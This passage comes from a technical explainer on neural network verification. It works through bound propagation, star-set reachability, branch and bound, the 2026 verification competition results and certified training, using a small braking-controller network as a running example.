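y ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.9

The smallest value in the box follows immediately, because both coefficients are positive and each reading can be as low as 0.5. It is 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.9 = 0.1. In general, if the final bound is A·x + k, its minimum over the box around x0 is

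A·x0 + k − epsilon × (sum of the absolute values in A)

CROWN does not need to solve a linear programme. In a deeper network, it must first find the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron by treating each neuron as an output and running the same backward calculation from there.

The upper line is always the top edge of the triangle, but the lower line can vary. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) explains that any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a tightest choice, meaning that no other valid line lies above it everywhere. A slope of 0 fits best when most of the neuron's range is negative, and a slope of 1 when most of it is positive. DeepZ, by contrast, must use the same slope for both lines.

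Zhang and colleagues reported in 2018 that letting the upper and lower lines have different slopes raised the certified radius by up to 26% over an earlier method with parallel lines. Their method took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. DeepPoly, from the same period, also uses one upper and one lower line with independent slopes. Both methods keep only one lower line at a time, whereas an approximate star keeps both lower edges of the triangle. The star can therefore be more precise, but it requires solving linear programmes.

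### Exact stars and the full set of unsafe inputs

An exact method splits the set at each unstable neuron into the inputs that turn the neuron on and those that turn it off, because the ReLU is linear on each part. The split adds one inequality to each part, so both are still stars. The next unstable neuron may split either part again.

The braking network needs a single split:

| Part of the box | Formula for y | Smallest y |
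|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ x2 (difference neuron on) | 2·x2 − 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x1 ≤ x2 (difference neuron off) | x1 + x2 − 0.4 | 0.6 |

The bound of 0.6 is exact. The advantage over the other methods grows with epsilon, as long as epsilon is at most 1 and the sum neuron stays on:

| Method | Lower bound on y | At epsilon = 0.5 | Proves robustness for epsilon below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.6 − 4·epsilon | −0.4 | 0.40 |
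| Zonotope, CROWN or approximate star | 1.6 − 3·epsilon | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Exact star | 1.6 − 2·epsilon | 0.6 | 0.80 |

When a network is unsafe, exact analysis can return every input that causes a failure, because each output star uses the same weights as the input star. The verifier adds the inequality for the forbidden region to each output star. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities give the unsafe inputs when applied to the input star.

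At epsilon = 0.9, for example, the braking network fails in two regions of the box. One is where x1 ≥ x2 and x2 ≤ 0.2, and the other is where x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0.4. Together they cover 5.7% of the box. A gradient attack would return one point from these regions. That point is enough to disprove robustness, but an engineer could not tell from it that the main problem is a low second reading.

The number of stars can double at every neuron, so an ACAS Xu aircraft network with 300 ReLUs could in theory produce 2^300 stars, or about 10^90. The actual number is usually much smaller because most neurons are stable within any one part of the set. In their 2019 tests, Tran and colleagues computed the reachable set of one of these networks for a close encounter and obtained 421 stars. Sixty of them overlapped the region forbidden by the rule being checked, which showed that the network violated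 it. Assembling the complete set of unsafe inputs from those 60 stars took just under a second.

A computed reachable set can also be used to check several rules about the same inputs. The stars are independent, so they can be processed in parallel on many cores. On one test, exact star analysis took 790 seconds with one core and 80 seconds with ten. Reluplex, which used only one core, took 653 seconds.

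Earlier exact methods used polyhedra, which describe a set by its boundaries or corners. Computing how a linear layer transforms a polyhedron is slow because the software must repeatedly convert between the two descriptions. Tran and colleagues found that the exact star method was more than 70 times faster on average, even though many of the polyhedron runs were stopped at a one-hour limit.

Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, made it practical again to describe sets by their corners by also storing how each set's corners, edges and faces connect. Their method can tell whether a neuron splits a set by checking which side of the neuron's boundary each corner lies on, without solving a linear programme. It can also trace unsafe outputs back to the inputs that produce them. The number of sets still grows exponentially in the worst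 case, however a tool describes them.

### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

The triangle is the tightest convex shape for a single ReLU. In 2019, Salman and colleagues measured how much a verifier could gain by using it perfectly at every neuron, in experiments that took more than 22 processor-years. They solved the full linear programmes for a range of digit and photograph classifiers, then compared the robustness radii with those from a much faster method and with the upper limits found by PGD attacks.

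The full linear programmes improved the certified radii only slightly. The smallest successful PGD attack was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius. Weak attacks could account for part of that gap, but on networks small enough for an exact verifier, the triangle-based results also fell well short of the exact answer. Salman and colleagues call this limit a convex relaxation barrier. It applies to DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and similar methods because they all enclose each neuron separately in a shape at least as large as the triangle.

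One way past the barrier is to use more information about each neuron. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) includes the weighted sum that feeds the ReLU and the known range of every input to that sum. The braking network shows why this helps. The difference neuron computes ReLU(x1 − x2), and x2 is at least 0.5, so its output can never exceed x1 − 0.5. Therefore

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − 0.5) − 0.4 = x2 + 0.1

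The smallest value of x2 + 0.1 is 0.6, which is the exact answer and requires no split. The triangle does not give this answer because it depends only on the range of x1 − x2, not on the individual readings x1 and x2. At (0.5, 0.5), it allows an output of 0.5, although x1 − 0.5 is 0 there.

Another option is to write inequalities that link several neurons in a layer. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses such inequalities to tighten the bounds in a branch-and-bound search, which splits selected neurons into cases and bounds the output in each. Both approaches gain precision by adding constraints, but these increase computing time, so a verifier has to use them selectively.

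### How NNV uses these methods

The NNV tool, which Tran's group introduced for cyber-physical systems, offers several of these methods. The user supplies a network, an input set and a safety rule. NNV computes the reachable set layer by layer and checks whether it overlaps the region the rule forbids. With exact stars, NNV returns either "safe" or "unsafe", and if the result is "unsafe" it also returns the complete set of counterexamples. If an over-approximated reachable set overlaps the forbidden region, NNV runs the network on sample inputs to look for a real failure and returns "unknown" if it finds none.

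The final check a tool uses can also affect the answer. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reduces a classifier's reachable set to one interval per class and requires the correct class's lowest score to exceed every rival's highest score. This is sound but can discard information about how the scores vary together. Suppose a rival scores h, which can be anything from 0 to 3, and the correct class scores h + 1. The correct class always scores 1 higher, but the check fails because its interval, 1 to 4, overlaps the rival's, 0 to 3. Minimising the difference between the scores over the star would prove robustness.

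Finding the range of each neuron takes most of the time in a star analysis, because the exact lower and upper bounds each require solving a linear programme. NNV first estimates the ranges from the limits on the individual weights, ignoring the inequalities that link them. This quick estimate shows that many neurons are stable, so NNV solves linear programmes only for the rest. A relaxed star analysis skips some of those programmes too and keeps the quick estimates for those neurons. The analysis remains sound, but the wider ranges produce taller triangles.

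The newest comparison comes from Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*. They ran the current version of the tool on 20 cases each for ACAS Xu rules 3 and 4, which forbid "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead, and on 50 cases from a benchmark called RL. The interval results come from a commercial verification library by MathWorks:

| Method | Rule 3: proved of 20 | Rule 4: proved of 20 | RL: proved of 50 | Average time per case (s) |
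|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.04–0.07 |
| Relaxed star | 1 | 1 | 32 | 0.08–0.30 |
| Approximate star | 10 | 9 | 32 | 0.14–0.90 |
| Exact star | 8 | 9 | 32 | 5.4–84 |

*Times are the lowest and highest of the three averages. The exact star's averages must exclude runs that reached the 15-minute limit.*

Intervals were too imprecise to prove any of the aircraft cases. The approximate star proved about half, in less than a second each. On rule 3 it proved more cases than the exact method, which ran out of time on nine. The relaxed star was less than a second faster and proved almost none of the aircraft cases, but on the RL benchmark it proved as many cases as the slower methods. The best choice therefore depends on the network, and it is sensible to try a fast method first and use a slower one only if the answer is "unknown".

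The methods had the same order of precision in older tests. In the first NNV paper, from 2020, Tran and colleagues tested rule 3 on all 45 aircraft networks, 42 of which obey it. The zonotope proved 2 of these in 3 seconds in total, the approximate star proved 29 in 52 seconds, and the exact star proved all 42 in 1,371 seconds. The exact method's timeouts in 2026 are therefore surprising, especially as the newer test used a more powerful computer.

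Depth affects the size of the advantage. In 2019, Tran and colleagues looked for the largest epsilon that each method could certify around one image of a handwritten 1:

| Network | Zonotope | DeepPoly | Approximate star | Exact star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hidden layers, 140 neurons | 0.00248 | 0.00255 | 0.00269 | 0.0036 |
| 5 hidden layers, 250 neurons | 0.0046 | 0.0051 | 0.0055 | timed out |
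| 2 hidden layers, 1,000 neurons | 0.0045 | 0.0049 | 0.0053 | timed out |
| 1 hidden layer, 4,000 neurons | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | timed out |

With one hidden layer, the three approximate methods tied, as the zonotope and the star do on the braking network. With more layers, the star's tighter shape gave it an advantage. But even the star certified only about three quarters of the exact radius on the smallest network. One image is not enough to show how large these differences usually are.

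Stars can also be slower than linear bound propagation. Tumlin and colleagues compared a relaxed star with MathWorks's version of DeepPoly on a small image classifier. Both proved all 25 test images robust at every epsilon from 1/255 to 8/255. DeepPoly took about 10 seconds at each epsilon, while the star's time rose from 6 seconds to 35 as epsilon increased.

### Images and max pooling

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) adapts star sets to sets of images. It keeps the image format because writing each image as a long list of numbers would obscure which pixels are neighbours. An ImageStar has an image as its centre and further images as its directions, with linear inequalities on the weights of these directions, as in a star set. If only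 one pixel can change, a single direction image is enough, with a 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else.

A convolution is a linear operation, so the tool can apply the filter separately to the centre image and to each direction image. It adds the filter's bias only to the centre image, since adding it to the directions would count it more than once. Average pooling, which replaces a block of pixels with their mean, is also linear, so the tool can compute its result exactly.

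Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each block, and which pixel is largest can change within the set. In an example from the ImageStar paper, a block contains two fixed values below 3, a fixed 3 and a pixel with value 4 + a, where a lies between −2 and 2. The uncertain pixel is the largest when a ≥ −1, and the fixed 3 is the largest when a ≤ −1. An exact analysis splits the ImageStar at a = −1. An approximate one introduces a new weight b for the maximum, with

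b ≥ 4 + a

b ≥ 3

b ≤ 6

These inequalities allow b to be as high as 6 for every value of a, although the real maximum reaches 6 only when a = 2. As with the ReLU, the approximation avoids a split by including impossible values.

Tran, Bak and colleagues tested the approximate method on three digit classifiers in 2020. The attacker could darken bright pixels, about 25 per image on average in the hardest setting. On the medium-sized network, ImageStars proved 88 of 100 images robust under the strongest darkening, compared with 38 for DeepPoly. The zonotope method proved none robust on any of the three networks.

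These figures probably overstate the advantage, because the researchers wrote their own versions of the rival methods. Their zonotope version took 93 seconds on an image that took ImageStars 0.74 seconds. The results were much closer when they used the original DeepZ software on a classifier of colour photographs. For the largest input sets, ImageStars proved 46 of 48 images robust and took 468 seconds, while DeepZ proved 44 and took 129 seconds.

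ImageStars also made it possible to analyse VGG16 and VGG19, photograph classifiers with more than 100 million parameters, on extremely small input sets. The researchers considered the images produced by adding between 98% and 98.00001% of a successful attack to an image of a bell pepper. These images form a short line segment, so they vary in only one direction, unlike a box in which every pixel can vary. On VGG19, the approximate method returned "unknown" for this set, while the exact method took 68 seconds to find a counterexample that the network labelled "strawberry".

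Tran, Bak and colleagues conclude that all such methods, including their own, can handle large networks only when the input set is small, partly because of the memory and time required. If 100 neurons are unstable in the first ReLU layer of VGG19, the approximate method adds 100 direction images, each with 224 × 224 × 64 values, which takes about 2.4 gigabytes. Finding the exact range of every value in a 224 × 224 × 32 array would take about ten hours at 0.01 seconds per linear programme. A claim that a tool has verified a network with millions of parameters therefore means little unless it also states the size and shape of the input set.

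The version of NNV that Tumlin and colleagues describe extends the same idea to video, graphs and uncertain network weights. It does not yet handle attention, the central mechanism in most large language and vision-language models.

### Smooth activation functions

Some networks, including many controllers, use smooth activation functions. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, does the same from −1 to 1. Neither has linear pieces, so splitting never produces an exact answer, and the exact star method does not apply. These functions also have no equivalent of a stable neuron, so the verifier has to approximate a sigmoid's output whenever its input can vary.

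Singh and colleagues enclose the sigmoid in a parallelogram too. The slope λ is the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u, and half the height of the parallelogram is

½ × (σ(u) − σ(l) − λ(u − l))

where σ is the sigmoid. For inputs between −1 and 1, this is about 0.03, so the approximation is very good. For inputs between −4 and 4, it is 0.41. The parallelogram is then 0.82 high at every point, although the sigmoid's entire output range is only 0.96, and the verifier has lost almost all information about how the output depends on the input. Smooth activations are therefore easy to approximate in small boxes and hard in large ones.

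CROWN bounds the sigmoid with separate upper and lower lines. At positive inputs, the sigmoid curves downwards, so a tangent lies above it and a straight line between the endpoints of the input range lies below it. At negative inputs, it curves upwards, so the tangent lies below it and the line between the endpoints lies above it. If the range includes both positive and negative inputs, CROWN looks for a line that passes through one endpoint and is tangent to the curve on the other side of 0.

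Other researchers have tried to preserve more of the activation function's curve. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* describes a 2019 method that uses the sigmoid's differential equation, σ′ = σ(1 − σ), to rewrite the network as a system that evolves over time, so that existing tools can analyse the network and the plant together. Early approaches of this kind often produced very loose sets. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) encloses the activation function within curved boundaries described by quadratic inequalities. For tanh, the method generates candidate inequalities from sampled points, then proves that they hold for every input between −20 and 20, because fitting the samples does not make an inequality sound.

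*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) bounds the output without enclosing the values of individual neurons. It uses a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast the output can change as the input moves. If the output is 0.6 at one point and K is 2, the output is at least 0.4 everywhere within a distance of 0.1. The algorithm evaluates the network at more and more points until these guaranteed lower limits are close enough to the smallest output found so far. It works for sigmoid, tanh and max pooling without special formulas because it needs only K and the network's outputs. However, the search is nested, one input dimension inside another, so it suits a controller that reads a few sensors much better than a classifier that reads every pixel of an image.

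## Exact answers, computing cost and training for verifiability

The time needed for an exact answer can double with every unstable neuron. Better software helps a great deal in practice, but a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that have no known one, because logic problems can be translated into questions about these networks.

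### A logic puzzle written as a network

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, such as "A or B or not C". Each clause contains three true-or-false variables or their negations, and is true if at least one of the three is true. Solving the formula means finding values for the variables that make every clause true, or showing that none exist. With 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations, far too many to try.

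The competition for verifiers includes a benchmark called SAT ReLU, which consists of 100 such puzzles rewritten as networks. Each network has one input per variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true, and one hidden layer. It has one hidden neuron per clause and two per variable, and the following construction uses the same number. For the clause "A or B or not C", compute

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

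The inner sum counts how many of the three parts are true. If none are true, the neuron outputs 1 and the clause gets the value 0. Otherwise, the neuron outputs 0 and the clause gets the value 1. The network's first output adds the values of all the clauses and subtracts one less than the number of clauses, so it reaches 1 only when every clause is true.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which would allow cheating. If every input is 0.5, the inner sum is 1.5 for every clause, and even an impossible formula appears to be satisfied. The two extra neurons for each variable prevent this:

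ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1)

This equals a when a is at most 0.5 and 1 − a when a is larger, so it is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. The second output is the sum of these values over all the variables. A counterexample is an input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0, and one exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Any exact verifier for ReLU networks can therefore solve 3-SAT.

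Katz and colleagues note that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, as is 3-SAT. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP can be translated into it. If a verifier always finished in polynomial time, P would equal NP, which most researchers doubt but nobody has disproved.

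One might hope that only networks with finely tuned weights are hard, and that a little randomness in the weights would make verification easy. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves otherwise. His construction uses four ReLUs per clause and a single output, whose largest value is

(number of clauses − smallest possible number of false clauses) / 3

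Eight clauses on three variables can cover all eight patterns of negation, so that every assignment makes exactly one clause false. The largest output is then 7/3, compared with 8/3 when all eight clauses can be true together. For long formulas, Soltanalian uses the known hard problem of distinguishing formulas that can be fully satisfied from those where every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. The gap between the largest outputs in the two cases then grows with the number of clauses, m. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight changes the verifier's correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

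So no exact verifier can be fast on average over this noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The theorem concerns the worst starting networks, so it does not imply that trained ones are usually hard to verify. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU puzzles, though these have up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. NNV, the star-set tool, found a solution to each of the 50 solvable puzzles but could not prove any of the other 50 unsolvable.

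### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-completeness does not determine how slow a verifier has to be. For more specific lower bounds, theorists long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables n. AI systems refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The algorithm was found by an internal Claude model and formalised in the proof language Lean. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October.

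At least one lower bound for network verification rests on a hypothesis that turned out to be false. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studies the simplest exact method, which goes through all the linear pieces of a network one by one. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons has at most roughly n^(h·d) pieces. For an ACAS Xu aircraft network with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, this bound is 50^30, or about 10^51. A version of the paper from September 2026 calls the method "essentially optimal" under the hypothesis. Without the hypothesis, a much faster method may exist.

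The refutation does not affect the same paper's NP-hardness results or its proof that verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. W[1]-hardness is evidence against the existence of any algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of inputs. It relies on a different assumption, which the refutation does not settle. Katz and colleagues' figure of 2^n cases for n ReLUs is also unaffected, because it describes the worst case for one method, not a lower bound for all methods.

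The refutation makes no practical difference to today's verifiers. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large.

### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers use branch and bound to avoid checking every case. Branch and bound splits only when a quick bound is too weak, whereas the exact star method splits the set at every unstable neuron it meets.

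To see this on the braking network, change its constant from 0.4 to 0.6:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.6

The box is the same as before, with epsilon = 0.5 around (1, 1). The zonotope, CROWN and the approximate star now all give a lower bound of −0.1, which proves nothing. A branch-and-bound verifier would proceed as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If it is above 0, the property is proved.
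2. If not, run an attack. If the attack finds a real failure, report it and stop.
3. Otherwise, pick an unstable neuron and make two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
4. Compute a bound for each case and discard those with a bound above 0. Repeat from step 2 with the cases that remain. When none remain, the property is proved.

| Case | Formula used for the bound | Lower bound on y |
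|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Difference neuron on | 2·x2 − 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Difference neuron off | x1 + x2 − 0.6 | 0.4 |

One split is enough here because the network has only one unstable neuron. With 20, there could be about a million cases, but the verifier usually discards many of them early. Fixing one neuron can also narrow the ranges of neurons in later layers and make some of them stable. Once every neuron in a case is fixed, only a linear problem remains, so the method is complete.

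The order of the splits affects computing time, because splitting a neuron that barely affects the margin doubles the number of cases and leaves both bounds almost as weak as before. The verifier NeuralSAT saves work with a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles. If it finds that no failure is possible with, say, neuron 3 on and neuron 8 off, it records that combination and skips every later case that contains it.

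A verifier can also split the input box. Cutting the braking network's box in half at x1 = 1 gives CROWN bounds of 0.07 for the lower half and 0.23 for the upper half. Both are above 0, so this split also proves the property, although both bounds are below 0.4. Input splitting works well for a controller with a few sensor readings but poorly for an image, where halving the range of one pixel among thousands changes very little. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, can split inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

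For smooth activation functions, the verifier can split a neuron's input range at any point. An earlier example enclosed the sigmoid between −4 and 4 in a parallelogram 0.82 high. Splitting that range at 0 gives two parallelograms, each 0.41 high, and further splits improve the approximation.

### How alpha,beta-CROWN improves its bounds

The verifier alpha,beta-CROWN combines branch and bound with the backward calculation of CROWN. The two Greek letters stand for numbers that it adjusts to get the highest lower bound it can. Their effect is visible in a quantity with a single unstable neuron:

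h = ReLU(d) − 0.5·d, with d between −1 and 1

This equals half the absolute value of d, so its smallest value is 0. CROWN replaces ReLU(d) with a line below it, α·d, where any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. The bound becomes

h ≥ (α − 0.5)·d ≥ −|α − 0.5|

A slope of 0 or 1 gives a bound of −0.5, while a slope of 0.5 gives the exact answer, 0. A real network has one or more such slopes for every unstable neuron, and the best value for each slope depends on the others. The verifier finds good values by gradient ascent. It calculates how the bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes a little in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. Because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, stopping early can weaken the result but cannot make it unsound.

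The β values come into play after a split. Suppose the verifier has split the neuron above and is looking at the case where it is on. There, h = 0.5·d and d is at least 0. But CROWN's quick formula for the minimum considers the whole input box, including points where d is −1, so it again gives −0.5. The split has gained nothing because the calculation ignores the condition that defines the case. The remedy is to subtract a multiple of that condition:

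h = 0.5·d ≥ 0.5·d − β·d, for any β of at least 0

This holds because d is not negative in this case. With β = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere in the box, and the bound is exact. The verifier gives each split neuron its own β and also adjusts these values by gradient ascent. The braking network does not need the β values because the lowest point of each formula already lies in the right part of the box.

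A linear programme could also account for the split conditions, but solving one for each of thousands of cases is slow. Bound propagation mostly multiplies matrices, as running a network does, and graphics processors (GPUs) are built to do this quickly for many cases at once.

For hard problems, the tool can also add inequalities that link several neurons or, for smaller networks, pass the problem to a commercial solver that treats each neuron's on-off state as a variable. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' account of a newer method, which uses the split conditions to remove parts of a case that cannot contain a failure. On one family of control problems, it more than halved both the problem size and the running time.

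### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues ran them on rented cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each case. The regular track, the main part of the competition, had 3,373 cases across 24 benchmarks, which the participants chose by vote. Tools received no bonus for speed. The best tool on each benchmark received a score of 100 and the others a proportional score, so a benchmark with 12 cases counted as much as one with 1,080.

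| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha,beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (93.8%) |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92.1%) |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79.4%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78.2%) |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 (59.0%) |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 (46.0%) |

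*The five leading tools and, for comparison, SuperSimple, which finished ninth.*

SuperSimple, the basic tool that starts with PGD, attempts proofs using CROWN, with and without optimised slopes, but never splits a case into smaller ones. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. This suggests that most of the extra work in a leading verifier goes into proofs, although the comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple also ran without a GPU.

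The winner, alpha,beta-CROWN, also came first in 2025. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines most of the established methods, including zonotopes, star sets and optimised slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers think may be new. Vibecheck received no penalties for wrong answers. Stony Brook's older star-based tool, nnenum, finished eleventh.

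### What "solved" covers

The winner's 93.8% is an average over very different problems. Nearly a third of the cases come from one sentence-classification benchmark, whose networks each have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The winner solved all 1,080 of these cases. Without them, its share falls to 90.9%.

The image tasks are closer to what a car's camera would need:

| Task | Network | Permitted change | Solved by the winner |
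|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | not stated | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million parameters | not stated | 177 of 200 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG16) | 138 million parameters | from one pixel to every pixel, amount not stated | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 0.9–1.8 million parameters, mostly limited to +1 or −1 | epsilon from 1 to 15 | 36 of 45 |
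| CIFAR-10 photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 parameters | epsilon = 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Object detection (YOLO) | simplified detector, images of 52 × 52 pixels | not stated | 66 of 72 |

*"Not stated" means that Ladner and colleagues do not give the figure.*

All 36 of the traffic-sign results are counterexamples, so no tool proved robustness in any case, even at the smallest epsilon. The competition counts counterexamples as solved cases, which is how the winner solved 80% of this benchmark without giving a car manufacturer any proof of robustness.

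The vision transformers have two or three layers and three attention heads, and they classify about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has about 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as these networks. Even with networks this small and an epsilon of a single brightness step, the winner left 77 of the 200 cases undecided.

The YOLO detector has a much smaller main network than the original YOLOv2. To pass, it must keep at least one bounding box that identifies the right object with enough confidence. This property would matter for a car that must keep detecting a pedestrian. The property does not rule out false detections elsewhere in the image, which could make the car brake unnecessarily.

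The benchmark developers chose cases to test the verifiers, so these percentages don't estimate how often a network is robust. For CIFAR-100, they left out images that plain CROWN could prove robust, so the winner's 80% applies to the harder images. For the vision transformers, they also left out images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 remaining cases, but the set had so few known counterexamples that the organisers had little chance of detecting false claims.

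The way a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. Relusplitter, another of the benchmarks, rewrites networks so that stable neurons become unstable while the output stays the same for every input. This leaves the network's robustness unchanged but gives a verifier more cases to split. Conversely, engineers can train a network so that its robustness is easy to prove.

### Training for robustness and for proofs

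Adversarial training builds attacks into the training process. For each batch of training images, an attack such as PGD looks for the change within the epsilon box that raises the loss most. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues describe the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

choose the weights to minimise: average over the training data of [ largest J(x + d) for d in the box ]

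The attack finds an input change that causes a large loss, but not necessarily the largest, so training against it guarantees nothing about the changes it misses. This training also does little to keep neurons stable, and a network that resists every known attack may still be too hard for a verifier to check.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) training replaces the attack with the interval method. For each training image, the algorithm computes the lowest score the intervals allow for the correct class and the highest they allow for each rival, then calculates the loss from this worst combination. The true loss can't exceed this value anywhere in the box, so lowering it makes a proof more likely. The calculation takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice, while PGD needs a gradient for every step.

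The drawback is that intervals are loose, and the training algorithm may give up useful behaviour to tighten them. In the braking network, let w be the weight of the difference neuron:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − w·ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.6

With epsilon = 0.5, the interval lower bound is 0.4 − w, which is −0.6 at the original weight of 1. IBP training would push w down. At w = 0.2 the bound is 0.2, so even the simplest verifier can prove that the car brakes. The true minimum is 0.4 at both weights, so training has made the network easier to verify at this input without making it more robust there.

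The new weight also changes what the car does at other inputs. At (1, 0.1), the original network outputs −0.4 and the car does not brake, while the retrained network outputs 0.32 and the car brakes. If not braking was correct, retraining has made the proof easier but the network less accurate.

Combined methods try to limit this loss. The simplest kind adds the two losses with a weight k between 0 and 1:

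(1 − k) × loss under attack + k × loss from intervals

With a small k, training can still fit the network to the data while putting some pressure on its intervals to stay narrow. One of the competition's vision transformers was trained this way, mainly with PGD and with a weight of 0.01 on the interval loss. Training can also use zonotopes instead of intervals, as in the verifier CORA's set-based training.

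Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, used a combined method called MTL-IBP to train six image classifiers for a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training. He then ran alpha,beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and epsilon | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
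| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

*Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images classified correctly.*

These are among the best certified classifiers available, but they are much less accurate than good classifiers trained without regard to robustness, which get well over 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs right. The first network in the table gets about one in six wrong even without an attack, and the verifier can certify only two thirds of its answers. Raising epsilon from 2/255 to 8/255 reduces standard accuracy to 57% and certified accuracy to about 35%. These error rates are too high for a camera network that a car relies on, even though CIFAR-10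 has only ten classes and tiny images.

The timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. Certified accuracy counts an image only if the verifier finishes its proof, so the true figure may be higher by as much as the timeout rate. At 2/255, the normal network is correct and robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of images, and the wide one on between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wide network could therefore be more robust even though its certified accuracy is lower. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, they would take almost 35 days if run one after another.

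For the competition, Kaulen chose ten images per network, including many that had been slow to verify or had timed out. The winner solved 38 of the 60 cases, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. Training for verifiability has therefore not removed the need for better verifiers. The combined methods preserve accuracy partly by accepting looser intervals, so the verifier has to do more case splitting.

### Sampling with a guarantee

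When exact analysis takes too long and over-approximation is too loose, another option is a method that does not cover every input. Tumlin and colleagues include one in NNV, based on a statistical technique called conformal inference. It uses only the network's outputs on sampled inputs, so it works for any architecture, and its computing time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run.

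The general procedure is simple. Draw random inputs from the perturbation set, run the network on them, and use some of the outputs to guess a region that contains most outputs, such as a box. Then draw m new inputs and measure how far each output lies outside that region. Sort these distances and enlarge the region by the k-th smallest. If another input is drawn at random in the same way, then

probability that its output lies in the enlarged region ≥ k/(m + 1)

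The new distance is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 distances. So with m = 999 new inputs and the region enlarged by the largest of their distances, the enlarged region contains a random input's output with probability at least 99.9%. If the enlarged region contains no unsafe outputs, a random input is safe with at least that probability.

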